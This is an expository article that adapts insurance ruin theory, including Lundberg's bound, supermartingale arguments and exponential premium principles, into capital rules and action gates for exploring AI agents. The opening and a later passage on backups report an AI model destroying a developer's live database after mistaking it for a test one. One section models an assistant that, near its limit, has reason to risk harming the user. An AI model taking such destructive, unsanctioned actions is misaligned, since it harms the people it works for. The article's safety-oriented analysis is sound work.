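# Applying ruin theory from insurance mathematics to learning agents that explore

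## Insurance ruin theory and the exploring agent

Ruin theory is the branch of insurance mathematics used to calculate how likely an insurer is to run out of capital. The question is whether it can also bound the chance that an agent learning by trial and error reaches a state it cannot recover from. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the AI model Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test database and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

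### The Cramér–Lundberg model

The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg (1876–1965) set out the basic model in his 1903 doctoral thesis. Other actuaries took little notice for nearly thirty years. No general theory of random processes existed at the time, and Lundberg published mostly in Swedish. In the 1930s the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér made the work mathematically rigorous, and it is now known as the Cramér–Lundberg model.

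An insurer starts with capital B. Customers pay premiums at a steady rate of c per year. Claims arrive at random moments, λ of them in an average year, and the chance of a claim in the next hour is the same whatever happened before (mathematicians call this pattern a Poisson process). Each claim has a random size Y with mean m, independent of the others. After t years, in which N claims have come in, the surplus is

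U(t) = B + ct − (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N).

Ruin is the first moment at which the surplus falls to zero or below. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* (Pham, 2008) presents the model in this form but lets the insurer continue at exactly zero, a difference that doesn't matter. Between claims the surplus can only rise, so ruin can only happen when a claim comes in, and it is enough to look at the surplus claim by claim. Each increment X is the premium income since the last claim minus the new claim, and the insurer's history becomes a sum of independent random steps. This form also suits a learning agent, since an agent acts in steps too.

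The premium rate has to cover expected claims of λm per year. Actuaries write it as c = (1 + θ)λm, where θ is the safety loading, the fraction by which premium income exceeds expected claims. The surplus grows by θλm a year on average. If θ is negative, the surplus shrinks and ruin is certain. If θ is zero, the surplus has no trend, but its swings widen over time until one exhausts the insurer's starting capital, however large, so ruin is still certain. The probability of ruin is below 1 only if θ is positive, which is called the net profit condition. Without a positive loading, more capital delays ruin but can't prevent it.

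With a loading, adding capital sharply lowers the chance of ruin. If claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, the probability of eventual ruin is exactly exp(−θB/((1 + θ)m))/(1 + θ). When θ is 10%, an insurer with no capital has a 91% chance of ruin. Capital worth 25 average claims lowers this to about 9%, and capital worth 50 lowers it to about 1%. The number of claims per year does not appear in the formula, because a busier insurer runs the same risk in less time. Lundberg's bound extends this exponential fall to a much wider class of claim-size distributions.

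### Agents that learn by exploring

The simplest setting for learning by trial is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. An agent chooses among several actions, called arms, each with its own unknown distribution of rewards. In each round it picks one arm and observes only that arm's reward. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) gives the example of testing two medicines. Each patient is a round, each medicine is an arm, and the reward is the effect on the patient, which can be negative. The agent explores when it gives a patient the medicine that looks worse on present evidence in order to learn more about it, and exploits when it gives the one that looks better. The reward lost while learning is called regret, defined as the expected total reward from using the best arm in every round minus the expected total that the agent collected.

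In an ordinary bandit problem, a bad round does no lasting damage because the next round offers the same arms. When actions have lasting effects, researchers use a Markov decision process instead. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

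Some of an exploring agent's moves cannot be undone. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, defines an irreversible state as one from which no sequence of permitted actions returns the system to its starting conditions. If the agent has at least an ε chance of entering such a state at every step, its chance of having avoided them all after t steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, which approaches zero as t grows.

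*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but Baumann and colleagues say this short-term average is misleading. Only about 37% of robots that always take the direct route survive 100 trips, and fewer than 1% survive 500. Since a destroyed robot earns nothing more, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards.

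The robot's designer knows about the crowd in advance, but an exploring agent may have to discover the dangers for itself. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, by Moldovan and Abbeel, simulates such an agent on a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it can see the heights of neighbouring squares only. Under R-max, a standard algorithm that rewards the agent for exploring the unknown, it walked into low ground that it could not leave. Moldovan and Abbeel's version allowed a step only if the heights already seen guaranteed a way back, and it still mapped the whole region from which return was possible.

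Most learning theory leaves such traps out. The guarantees of most exploration algorithms hold only if the agent can reach every state from every other, and Moldovan and Abbeel note that this is rarely true in practice. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes the same criticism of much of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) write that nearly all learning theory assumes the agent can recover from any error. They add that some definitions of regret can hide the damage, because they compare the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent has reached. Under these definitions, an agent stuck in a state where every action is equally bad adds no further regret.

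### Matching the parts

Ruin theory studies how to avoid crossing a boundary when the crossing can't be undone. The table pairs each part of the insurer's model with a counterpart for an agent.

| Term | For an insurer | For an exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capital (B) | Money it holds at the start | Loss it can take before it has to stop |
| Claim | Payment of random size at a random time | Loss from an action that turned out badly |
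| Premium | Price of taking on a risk | Gain an action must offer before the agent may try it |
| Safety loading (θ) | Fraction by which premium income exceeds expected claims | Fraction by which expected gains exceed expected losses |
| Reserve | Capital set aside for claims that are expected, or have occurred but are not yet visible | Part of the budget withheld for expected losses, or for damage already done but not yet visible |
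| Ruin | Surplus at zero or below | Budget at zero or below, standing for entry into an unrecoverable state |

Capital and ruin already have published counterparts in bandit problems. Riou and colleagues give a bandit agent a budget B, add each reward to it, and stop the agent in the first round that leaves the budget at zero or less. The budget corresponds to the insurer's surplus, with rewards as its increments. If the agent can lose at most 1 per round and B is larger than the number of rounds, ruin is impossible and the problem reduces to the ordinary bandit problem.

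The rows for premium and loading fit less closely. They are a proposed translation, with no published result behind them in this form. An insurer collects premiums whether or not claims arrive, and can raise them. An agent isn't paid to explore. Its income comes from the rewards of its actions, mostly those it already has reason to think good, and it cannot raise those rewards. A premium for an agent therefore has to work as a requirement that an action must meet before the agent will take it. The insurer also usually has years of claims from which to estimate λ and m, while an untried action has no record.

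### What can serve as an agent's capital

Capital is easiest to interpret when it is money. Riou and colleagues describe an investor who starts with capital B, chooses one of several securities each round and has to stop when nothing is left. In their medical example, the capital is the harm that the organisers are prepared to tolerate. An ethics committee, say, sets B before the trial, and the trial ends once the cumulative effect on patients has fallen to −B. Nobody owns this capital, which exists because someone with authority set its value.

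In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) treat a user's patience as capital. In their example, an AI assistant gains 10 points when the user is satisfied, loses 20 when the user is dissatisfied and loses 100 when the user is very dissatisfied. The user ends the conversation when the points reach zero. Suppose the assistant has 10 points and one answer left to give. A moderate answer is worth 7 points on average, and a very detailed one 4.5, because it carries a 5% chance of the 100-point loss. But because the assistant stops at zero, it can lose only the 10 points it has, which raises the averages to 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one. Near ruin, an agent that maximises its own total therefore has reason to risk harming someone else. The designer has to count the full loss against the agent, or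 stop it while it still has points left to absorb a loss.

A battery-powered agent's capital is its charge. ONERA's *Apprentissage et Planification sous Risque de Ruine* (2022), a presentation on learning under risk of ruin from the French aerospace laboratory, lists drones and satellites among the possible applications. The insurer's pattern of steady income and sudden large losses is reversed here, since charge drains steadily and comes back in lumps. Gains and losses are still measured in the same unit, though, so the surplus remains meaningful.

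A permitted number of failures is a weaker kind of capital because nothing refills it, as if an insurer had no premium income. Moldovan and Abbeel consider a robot helicopter that practises aerobatics with an inexact model of its own flight. Crashes are expensive to repair, and nobody can rule them out. If the owner allows five crashes and each flight has a 1% chance of one, the allowance lasts 500 flights on average, and it is certain to run out if the flights never stop. Such an allowance makes sense for a training period of fixed length but gives no protection beyond it.

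Distance from danger fits ruin theory least well. Moldovan and Abbeel suggest that experts can specify the safe states for some systems. Experienced pilots, for example, can give ranges of pitch, roll and velocity within which a helicopter would land safely if its controls shut down. The distance to the edge of those ranges could serve as the surplus, but ten metres of clearance provides less safety at high speed than at a hover. A helicopter that is drifting towards the edge also tends to keep drifting, so the increments are far from independent. Distance can serve as the surplus only after someone has worked out how safe each state is, which is harder than measuring the distance.

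### Harm that adds up

These methods work only if harm adds up and can be measured before it becomes final. If each bad step takes a limited amount from the same stock, the agent can grow more careful as the stock shrinks. But if one step can lead from full capital to a dead end, the agent can't use its surplus to see the danger coming, and the size of B doesn't affect the risk. The robot in the crowd has this problem, because after 99 lucky trips it has thousands of points but still faces the same 1% risk on the next trip. Plaut and colleagues describe the extreme case as the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which.

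The condition depends on who holds the capital. A fire that is a total loss to a household is one claim among many to its insurer, and an operator with a large fleet can likewise treat a destroyed robot as a cost. In Baumann and colleagues' figures, the direct route earns 9.1 points more per trip than the safe one, after allowing for lost deliveries. If a new robot costs 700 points, the expected cost of destruction is 7 points per trip, so the operator has a loading of 30% and the Cramér–Lundberg reasoning applies. If a robot costs more than 910 points, the loading is negative and a fleet of any size will eventually be ruined. Even a positive loading does not protect the individual robot. When the individuals are patients in a trial, that limit is a moral one, and no choice of B removes it.

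Backups similarly change the level at which harm becomes irreversible. Deleting a database is ruin if no copy exists, but only an ordinary claim if a complete and recent copy lets someone restore it, which takes some hours of work. The case Antipov reported fell somewhere between the two.

Measurement can fail even when the harm is visible. *REVERSAL-BENCH* gives the example of an object that has dropped to the floor outside a robot's reach. One way to detect irreversible changes is to train a classifier to distinguish a sequence of states from the same sequence run backwards. An object at rest looks the same in both directions, so the classifier cannot tell a harmless pause from a permanent loss, and an agent that relied on it would record no claim for the dropped object.

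### How far the two fields have met

Much of the work connecting ruin theory and machine learning so far uses learning algorithms as tools for insurers, and the ruin it considers is the insurer's rather than the learning agent's. *A Hybrid Framework for Reinsurance Optimization* (2025) and *Optimal risk mitigation by deep reinsurance* (2024) both work with versions of the Cramér–Lundberg surplus and use machine learning to decide how much risk an insurer should pass on to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. In the second paper's base model, an insurer without reinsurance has a ruin probability of about 34%.

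Bandit researchers took the idea of ruin from the theory of gambling. In the *Gambler's Ruin Bandit Problem* of Akbarzadeh and Tekin (2016), the agent plays many rounds, each of which ends at a goal or at a dead end. Ruin at a dead end stops only that round, so the agent can learn from it and try again. In *Open Problem*, Perotto et al. (2019) asked how to define regret, and what strategy to follow, when a bandit agent can run out of budget and never play again. Riou and colleagues offered an answer three years later, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues extended the setting to AI agents that act for a human.

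The work closest to a direct treatment is Chen (2026), *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, which comes from a university department of insurance. It assigns a toll to every action of an AI agent that has outside effects, such as a payment or a change to a database. The toll is the risk of carrying out the action minus the risk of a safe substitute that the contract names in advance, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. A gate allows the action only if a cautious estimate of its toll is no more than the remaining budget, and then deducts that estimate. If, with probability 1 − δ, every estimate is at least as high as the true toll, then with at least that probability the true tolls of the executed actions never add up to more than the initial budget.

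A companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), tested the scheme on database changes, customer refunds, and retail and airline bookings. The capital at which the gate released half of the agents' authority to act varied 22-fold between these settings, from 289 to 6,457 units. In a live test, three AI models proposed changes to a real database, and the gate prevented all losses at a low budget, partly because a gate with little capital blocks many actions.

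Chen's agent has a reserve, as an insurer does, but no income. In the budget theorem the budget only falls, because actions that reduce risk earn no credit, and in the companion paper whatever the gate reserves for losses that never occur is not returned. Without income there is no safety loading, so the agent cannot keep taking risks indefinitely while its ruin probability stays below a chosen level. No published work appears to apply capital, loading and Lundberg's bound together to an agent that learns by exploring, but the mathematics is closely related. Chen's reference measure for the risk of a loss Y is (1/γ) log E[exp(γY)], where E stands for the average. When Y is −X, the loss in one step, the positive γ that makes this measure zero is the adjustment coefficient, which governs how fast an insurer's ruin probability falls as its capital grows.

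## The Lundberg bound for an agent that chooses its own risks

The adjustment coefficient measures how favourable a gamble is for the size of its losses. To find it, take the increment X from one step and work out the average of exp(−sX) for larger and larger values of s. This exponential gives more weight to losses than to gains, and the difference increases with s. At s = 0 the average is 1. If the step has a positive average gain, the average of exp(−sX) first dips below 1. Provided that losses are possible but very large ones are rare enough, it later climbs without limit. The curve is convex, so it returns to 1 exactly once, as Pham shows. The value of s at that point is the adjustment coefficient r:

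E[exp(−rX)] = 1, with r > 0.

For a bet that gains one unit with probability p and loses one with probability q = 1 − p, the equation p·exp(−r) + q·exp(r) = 1 has the positive solution r = ln(p/q). A 60% chance of gain gives r = 0.405 and a 51% chance gives r = 0.040. Doubling the stake halves r. When the average gain is small compared with the standard deviation, r is close to twice the average gain divided by the variance.

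### Lundberg's inequality

Lundberg's inequality bounds the probability of ruin from starting capital B by exp(−rB). The usual modern proof relies on a martingale, a random process whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. The proof uses a danger score Dₙ = exp(−rUₙ), where Uₙ is the surplus after n steps. The score is close to 0 when the surplus is large and at least 1 when the surplus is zero or negative.

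1. Each step multiplies the score by exp(−rX), which averages 1 and does not depend on the past. The score is therefore a martingale. With the 60% bet and a surplus of 2, for instance, the score is (2/3)² = 0.444. A gain takes it to 0.296 and a loss to 0.667, and 0.6 × 0.296 + 0.4 × 0.667 is again 0.444.
2. Stop the process at ruin or after N steps, whichever comes first. No stopping rule of this kind changes the expected value of a martingale, so the expected score at the stop is still exp(−rB), its value at the start.
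3. If ruin has happened, the score is at least 1. Otherwise it is still positive. The expected score is therefore at least as large as the probability of ruin within N steps.
4. That probability is then at most exp(−rB). Since N does not appear in the bound, the same limit applies to ruin at any time.

The third step discards two quantities: the amount by which the score exceeds 1 at ruin, and the score on the paths that survive. The second disappears in the long run, because a surviving surplus with a positive average gain grows without limit. Grandell (1991), in *Finite Time Ruin Probabilities and Martingales*, keeps the first and gets an exact identity,

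P(ruin) = exp(−rB) / E[exp(−rU_T) | ruin],

where U_T is the surplus at the moment of ruin. The bound is loose only to the extent that the last loss overshoots zero.

A walk with steps of plus or minus 1 that starts from a whole number of units, B, cannot overshoot zero. The denominator is therefore 1, and the ruin probability is exactly (q/p)^B, where q is the chance of a loss and p is the chance of a gain.

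Exponential claims do overshoot, but the amount is easy to calculate. If m is the mean claim and θ the safety loading, the adjustment coefficient is r = θ/((1 + θ)m). The exponential distribution is memoryless, so the part of the ruin-causing claim that the insurer can't pay has the same distribution as a whole claim. The denominator is then 1/(1 − rm) = 1 + θ, which gives the exact formula already quoted, exp(−rB)/(1 + θ). With a loading of 10%, Lundberg's bound is therefore 10% too high at every level of capital.

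### Letting the agent choose

The insurer in this proof makes no decisions. An agent looks at what has happened so far and picks its next action accordingly, so its increments are neither independent nor identically distributed. The proof survives if every action that the agent picks satisfies one condition, with the same r > 0 throughout:

E[exp(−rX) | past] ≤ 1.

"Past" means everything the agent has observed before choosing, including the result of any coin it tosses to decide. Each step now multiplies the danger score by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1 for any past and any permitted action. The expected next score therefore never exceeds the current one, which makes the score a supermartingale. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) states this property of products as a lemma and calls it obvious.

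Ville's inequality covers the rest. A supermartingale that starts at D₀ and never goes below zero has a probability of at most D₀/a of ever reaching the level a. Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single moment fixed in advance. Ville's covers all moments together, and *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) points out that this makes it strictly stronger. To prove it, repeat steps 2 to 4 above, with a stopped score whose expected value may fall but can't rise. Ruin means that the score reaches 1, and the score starts at exp(−rB), so

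P(ruin at any time) ≤ exp(−rB),

however the agent chooses among the permitted actions.

The original proof used independence only in its first step, to ensure that the factor still averaged 1 after any history. The new condition requires that directly. The proof used identical distributions only to give every step the same r. When actions have different adjustment coefficients, the smallest one works for all of them, since an action that meets the condition at one r also meets it at every smaller positive r. Schmidt (1989), in *A Note on Positive Supermartingales in Ruin Theory*, had already shown for independent steps that an average of at most 1 is enough and that an exact root need not exist.

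Suppose an agent can bet either one unit or five, with a 60% chance of winning each time. The coefficients are 0.405 for the one-unit bet and 0.081 for the five-unit bet. The smaller coefficient gives the bound exp(−0.081B), so 86 units of capital keep the lifetime ruin probability below 0.1%. The bound holds even if the agent raises its stake after every loss to win the money back, or always takes the most dangerous bet. It also holds if the agent sometimes doesn't bet, since an increment of zero multiplies the score by 1.

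The condition must hold given the past, not just on average. A one-unit bet that wins 80% of the time after a win but only 30% of the time after a loss wins 60% of the time in the long run. Calculated from that long-run figure alone, the probability of ruin starting with 18 units is 0.07%. The true probability is 6.9% if the last bet won and 9.0% if it lost, roughly 100 to 130 times as high. After a loss the bet has a negative average gain, so the condition fails at every r and the agent would have to stop.

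An edge that is positive only on average over time isn't enough either. *Exponential bounds for the tail probability of the supremum of an inhomogeneous random walk* (2018) has an example in which an insurer earns 1 per period, pays claims of 10 in each of the first two periods and never pays another. It profits in every later period, but if it starts with capital of 18, it has nothing left after two periods. No bound of the form exp(−rB) with positive r can hold in this case. An exponential bound may still hold with a constant larger than 1 in front, and Zhou, Sakhanenko and Guo (2020), in *Exponential bounds of ruin probabilities for non-homogeneous risk models*, derive such bounds for premiums and claims that vary with the season. Their results allow the distributions to differ between periods but still require independence, so they do not cover an agent that reacts to its own losses.

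### Where the adaptive bound comes from

Ville published the inequality in 1939. It is often named after Joseph Doob, who acknowledged Ville's priority, according to *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018). Actuaries began using martingales explicitly after Gerber's *Martingales in risk theory* (1973). Martingales have since become a standard technique, according to Sorensen's *A Semimartingale Approach to Some Problems in Risk Theory*.

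The closest precedent for the agent version is a second paper by Gerber, *The Surplus Process as a Fair Game*. In it, an insurer and its supervisors agree on a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of surplus. The company may then make only decisions that leave the expected utility of its surplus unchanged. Gerber does not assume that the surplus behaves the same way over time, or that its future depends only on its present level. The company may also use information from outside its own accounts.

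If the utility has an upper limit, it can be rescaled into a function v that equals 1 at a surplus of zero and falls towards 0 as the surplus grows. The ruin probability is then at most v(B), an inequality that Gerber credits to Dubourdieu. Gerber shows that the inequality still holds if decisions may also raise expected utility, which is the supermartingale case. Exponential utility gives v(B) = exp(−rB). The adaptive bound is therefore a published result about insurers, and this section only reinterprets the company's decisions as the actions of a learning agent.

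Statisticians derived the same kind of bound while looking for guarantees that stay valid however long data collection continues. Howard and colleagues add up the differences between each outcome and its expected value given the past, and bound the chance that this running total ever crosses a rising straight line. Ruin is such a crossing, because the surplus reaches zero when the accumulated shortfall relative to expectations equals the starting capital plus all the expected gains so far. The starting capital is therefore the height at which the line starts, and the expected gain per step is its slope.

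Later actuarial work has studied insurers that control their own risks, though often in a narrower sense. In *Inequalities for the ruin probability in a controlled discrete-time risk process*, Diasparra and Romera (2010) derive Lundberg inequalities for an insurer that buys reinsurance under a constant policy. Romera and Runggaldier note that the policy with the lowest ruin probability is hard to find explicitly, so they choose the one with the lowest upper bound on that probability.

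In Pham's model, an insurer may put any amount into a stock and change that amount at any time. If the stock has a nonzero average return, trading it raises the best achievable exponent above r. The insurer can reach this exponent by holding one fixed amount of stock, whatever its surplus. Under a further condition on the size of claims, no strategy that reacts to the surplus achieves a higher exponent, and reacting changes the ruin probability by at most a constant factor.

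### The capital rule

Setting exp(−rB) equal to the tolerated ruin probability δ gives the capital that is enough:

B = log(1/δ)/r.

*Decision-Centric Large Deviations for Data-Driven Capital Buffers in Ruin Models* (Henkes, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) gives this rule for an insurer that knows the distribution of its gains and losses. By the adaptive bound, the rule also applies to an agent that knows an r valid for all its permitted actions. For bets of one unit, it gives these amounts, rounded up to whole units.

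| Chance of gain | r | Capital for δ = 0.01 | Capital for δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.099 | 5 | 7 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 12 | 18 |
| 55% | 0.201 | 23 | 35 |
| 51% | 0.040 | 116 | 173 |
| 50.1% | 0.004 | 1,152 | 1,727 |
| 50% | none | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

The required capital depends more on the agent's edge than on the ruin probability it tolerates. Cutting the tolerated ruin probability tenfold adds log(10)/r to the capital, which is about 6 units at a 60% win probability and 58 at 51%. Cutting the edge tenfold, by lowering the win probability from 51% to 50.1%, multiplies the required capital by ten.

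The rule also covers the fleet operator from the earlier delivery example, who pays 700 points to replace a destroyed robot. The equation for r gives about 0.00073, so keeping the lifetime ruin probability to 0.1% requires a reserve of about 9,500 points, the price of 13 or 14 robots. This assumes that robots are lost independently of one another.

A designer who doesn't know the full distribution can still get a valid r from two facts about the permitted actions. If, given the past, each action has an average gain of at least μ and outcomes within a range of width w, the results that Howard and colleagues collect for bounded steps give r = 8μ/w². For one-unit bets, w is 2, so r is 2μ, which is 0.4 at a 60% chance of gain and 0.04 at 51%. These values are close enough to the exact ones that the capital requirements are still 18 and 173.

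The shortcut does much worse when large losses are rare. An action that gains 1 unit 99% of the time and loses 19 otherwise has μ = 0.8 and w = 20. The shortcut gives r = 0.016 and a capital requirement of 432 units at δ = 0.001. The true coefficient is 0.138, and 51 units are enough. A designer who doesn't know how often the large loss happens has to hold more than eight times as much capital.

### Assumptions and slack

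The bound requires an r that is known in advance and valid for every permitted action. An exploring agent usually has to estimate the odds, and if it overestimates r, it will hold too little capital. The losses must also have light tails. For a heavy-tailed loss, the average of exp(−rX) is infinite at every positive r, so the agent can't meet the condition by choosing a smaller r.

The requirement of a positive edge restricts exploration the most. Because the exponential function is convex, E[exp(−rX)] can be at most 1 only if the average of X is at least zero, and the only step with an average of exactly zero that qualifies is one that never gains or loses anything. An action that loses on average therefore fails at every r, even if the agent would learn something valuable from it. This rules out even a small trial with an expected loss of a hundredth of a unit, unless other income in the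 same step covers the loss.

When the assumptions hold, the bound overestimates the probability of ruin. For a fixed distribution of steps, Henkes and colleagues note that this probability falls at exactly the rate r when capital is large, so ignoring the overshoot increases the required capital by only a roughly fixed amount. For δ = 0.001, the rule would require an insurer with exponential claims and a 10% loading to hold capital equal to 76 average claims, although 75 would be enough.

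An agent with a varied menu of actions can have to hold far more capital than its actual bets require, because its capital has to cover the worst permitted action even if it never takes that action. The agent that could bet one unit or five needed 86 units. If it only ever bets one unit, its true ruin probability from 86 units is below one in a quadrillion. Removing the five-unit bet would cut the requirement from 86 units to 18 without changing this agent's behavior.

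### Ruin before a horizon

Everything so far concerns ruin over an unlimited lifetime, but many agents run for a fixed number of steps, and over a short run the risk can be much smaller. Grandell tabulates ruin probabilities for an insurer with exponential claims, a loading of 5% and capital worth 10 average claims. Its lifetime ruin probability is 59%, but the probability is only 3.7% over the time in which it expects 10 claims, 35% over 100 expected claims and 57% over 1,000. If ruin happens, the time it takes tends to be proportional to the starting capital. Here it is about 19 expected claims for each average claim of capital, or about 190 in total. Over much longer horizons, the risk is nearly the same as the lifetime risk.

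The same proof gives a bound for a horizon of N steps. Choose any s > 0 and suppose that every permitted action satisfies E[exp(−sX) | past] ≤ G, where G may now be larger than 1. Dividing exp(−sUₙ) by Gⁿ makes it a supermartingale again, and Ville's inequality gives

P(ruin within N steps) ≤ G^N · exp(−sB).

Grandell gives a version of this bound for a fixed distribution, and Zhou and colleagues give one for independent steps. The extension to an agent that chooses its actions follows from the argument above. A larger s makes the bound fall faster with capital but also increases G, so the best s depends on N. Such bounds can be crude over short runs. For a 10-claim horizon, Grandell reports a bound of 15%, while the true probability of ruin is 3.7%.

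With a 51% chance of gain and a horizon of 1,000 one-unit bets, the formula lowers the capital needed for δ = 0.001 from the lifetime figure of 173 units to 98. At 10,000 bets, it gives no reduction. A finite horizon also allows actions with no edge. For fair bets, the ruin probability within N steps is at most exp(−B²/(2N)), so 118 units are enough for 1,000 bets and 372 for 10,000, but no amount is enough for an unlimited number of bets. An agent can therefore make some fair or slightly unfavourable trials if their number is strictly limited.

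That limit has to apply to the agent's whole period of operation. If its operator restores the capital and restarts the agent after every 1,000 bets, each run may carry a 0.1% risk of ruin, but the chance of at least one ruin over 100 independent runs can reach 9.5%.

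## Premium rules as a price on exploratory actions

Lundberg's bound applies to an agent only while every action it takes satisfies E[exp(−rX)] ≤ 1, given the past. An insurer can't change the claims a customer will bring, but it can meet this condition for most risks by charging a high enough premium. An agent can't raise the gain an action offers, so it calculates the premium an insurer would charge for the possible loss and takes the action only if the gain is at least as large as that premium.

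Gerber's *On Additive Premium Calculation Principles* defines a premium principle as a rule that assigns a premium P to any risk based only on the distribution of its loss Y. If the premium is infinite, the risk is uninsurable.

### Three premium principles

The expected-value principle adds a fixed percentage to the average loss, so P = (1 + θ)E[Y]. It applies the safety loading of the Cramér–Lundberg model to each risk separately, and for a given loading the premium depends only on the average loss.

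The variance principle, P = E[Y] + β·Var[Y], sets a higher premium for losses that vary more. Gerber finds two faults in this rule. It gives a risk with rare large losses the same premium as any other risk with the same mean and variance, and the premium can exceed the most the customer could lose. For example, with β = 0.3, a risk that costs either 0 or 10 with equal probability gets a premium of 12.5.

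The exponential principle sets

P = (1/r) log E[exp(rY)].

An insurer that collects P and pays Y has the increment X = P − Y, so E[exp(−rX)] equals exp(−rP) times E[exp(rY)]. This product is 1 exactly when P is the exponential premium, so every risk priced this way has the adjustment coefficient r. Gerber concludes that a company that always charges this premium keeps its coefficient constant, and so keeps its ruin probability below exp(−rB).

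The table compares the principles for an insurer with 50 units of capital and a tolerated ruin probability of 0.1%, which gives r = log(1000)/50 = 0.138. The two risks in the table both have an average loss of 0.1 per step. The last column is Lundberg's bound for an insurer that takes the 1% risk at every step.

| Principle | Premium for a 10% chance of losing 1 | Premium for a 1% chance of losing 10 | Ruin bound for the 1% risk |
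|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, θ = 6.5% | 0.107 | 0.107 | 53% |
| Variance, β = r/2 | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.75% |
| Exponential | 0.106 | 0.213 | 0.1% |

A loading of 6.5% is just enough for the frequent small loss, but for the rare large one it leaves the insurer with roughly an even chance of ruin. A single loading would have to be 113% to be enough for both, and the insurer would then turn away many harmless risks.

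The variance principle comes closer because it approximates the exponential principle. Written as a series, the exponential premium is the average loss, plus r/2 times the variance, plus further terms that depend on skewness and other features of the tail. When losses are normally distributed, the further terms are zero and the two principles agree. Here they are not zero, and dropping them raises the ruin bound more than sevenfold.

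Gerber also asks which principles are additive, meaning that the premium for two independent risks together is the sum of their separate premiums. Among principles derived from a utility function, only those based on linear or exponential utility are additive. Under linear utility, the premium is just the average loss, and without a loading ruin is certain. The exponential principle is therefore the only useful one in this family that lets an agent set a premium for each action without listing everything else it might do.

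### Pricing from the top down

The capital rule B = log(1/δ)/r gives the capital needed when r is known. In *Premium Calculation from Top Down*, Bühlmann instead solves it for r. The insurer first chooses its capital and the ruin probability it will tolerate. Together these determine r, which in turn determines the exponential premium for every risk. Bühlmann credits the discrete-time derivation to de Finetti (1939) and the continuous-time derivation to Gerber.

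Bühlmann argues against setting premiums from the bottom up, that is, choosing a fair-looking premium for each risk without checking whether the total keeps the company solvent. The right premium for a risk also depends on the insurer's capital and portfolio. In his example, an insurer holds five risks with an average loss of 5 and twenty with an average loss of 1, all with exponentially distributed losses. It tolerates a 1% ruin probability, and its investors want 5% a year on their capital. More capital lowers the loading needed for safety but costs more in dividends, and the total premium is lowest with capital of 81.7.

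At that point the insurer charges 53.2 for expected claims of 45. Half of the extra 8.2 goes to the investors and half is added to the surplus. Bühlmann divides the total among the risks by the variance principle, which gives the larger risks a loading of 28% and the smaller ones 5.6%. Similarly, whoever provides an agent's capital by letting it lose B gives up other uses for that money or that tolerance for harm.

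### The exponential gate

The agent's rule follows from the same two choices. The designer sets B and δ, and the agent computes

r = log(1/δ)/B

and tries an action only if E[exp(−rX)] ≤ 1. By the adaptive form of Lundberg's bound, this keeps its lifetime ruin probability at or below δ. Bühlmann's formula is a published result about insurers. Its use as a gate on an agent's actions is a derivation that combines it with the adaptive bound.

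Take an action that loses 10 with probability 1% and otherwise gains g, with δ = 0.001. The condition is

0.99·exp(−rg) + 0.01·exp(10r) ≤ 1.

The action breaks even at a gain of 0.10. The gate requires more, depending on the capital:

| Starting capital | r | Smallest gain allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.138 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.345 | 1.07 |
| 16 | 0.432 | 3.19 |
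| 15 | 0.461 | no gain is enough |
| 10 | 0.691 | no gain is enough |

With a large capital, the gate requires a gain only slightly above break-even. At 20 units, it requires more than ten times break-even. At 15 units and below, the loss term is at least 1, so no gain can satisfy the condition. In general, if an action loses L with probability p, a finite gain can satisfy the condition only if p is less than δ raised to the power L/B. When the loss equals the whole capital, p must be below δ. With 10 units of capital, for example, the first attempt would carry a 1% chance of ruin, ten times what the designer accepts.

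The price also depends on when the gain arrives. An insurer collects its premium before it knows whether there will be a claim, while this agent gains nothing when it loses. An agent paid in advance would need 0.21 at capital 50 and 0.77 at capital 20. At capital 10 it would need 3.47, and the action would be allowed because the payment would keep the agent solvent through the first loss.

Applying the condition to each action separately is stricter than the proof requires. Let the charge for an action be (1/r) log E[exp(−rX)], which is positive if the action fails the gate and negative if it passes with a margin. The bound of δ still holds if the agent keeps the running total of its charges at or below zero. This is because the danger score exp(−rU) multiplied by exp(−r × total charges so far) is a martingale that starts at exp(−rB). At ruin the product is at least 1, so Ville's inequality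 applies as before.

With this account, an agent can run trials that lose on average. At capital 50, a one-unit bet that wins with probability 60% has a charge of −0.13. After 100 such bets, the agent has a credit of about 13.3 units, while its winnings average 20. The credit would cover 62 trials of an action that loses 10 with probability 1% and otherwise yields only information, since each trial has a charge of 0.21. The agent's lifetime probability of ruin would still be at most 0.1%.

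### Recomputing r as the surplus changes

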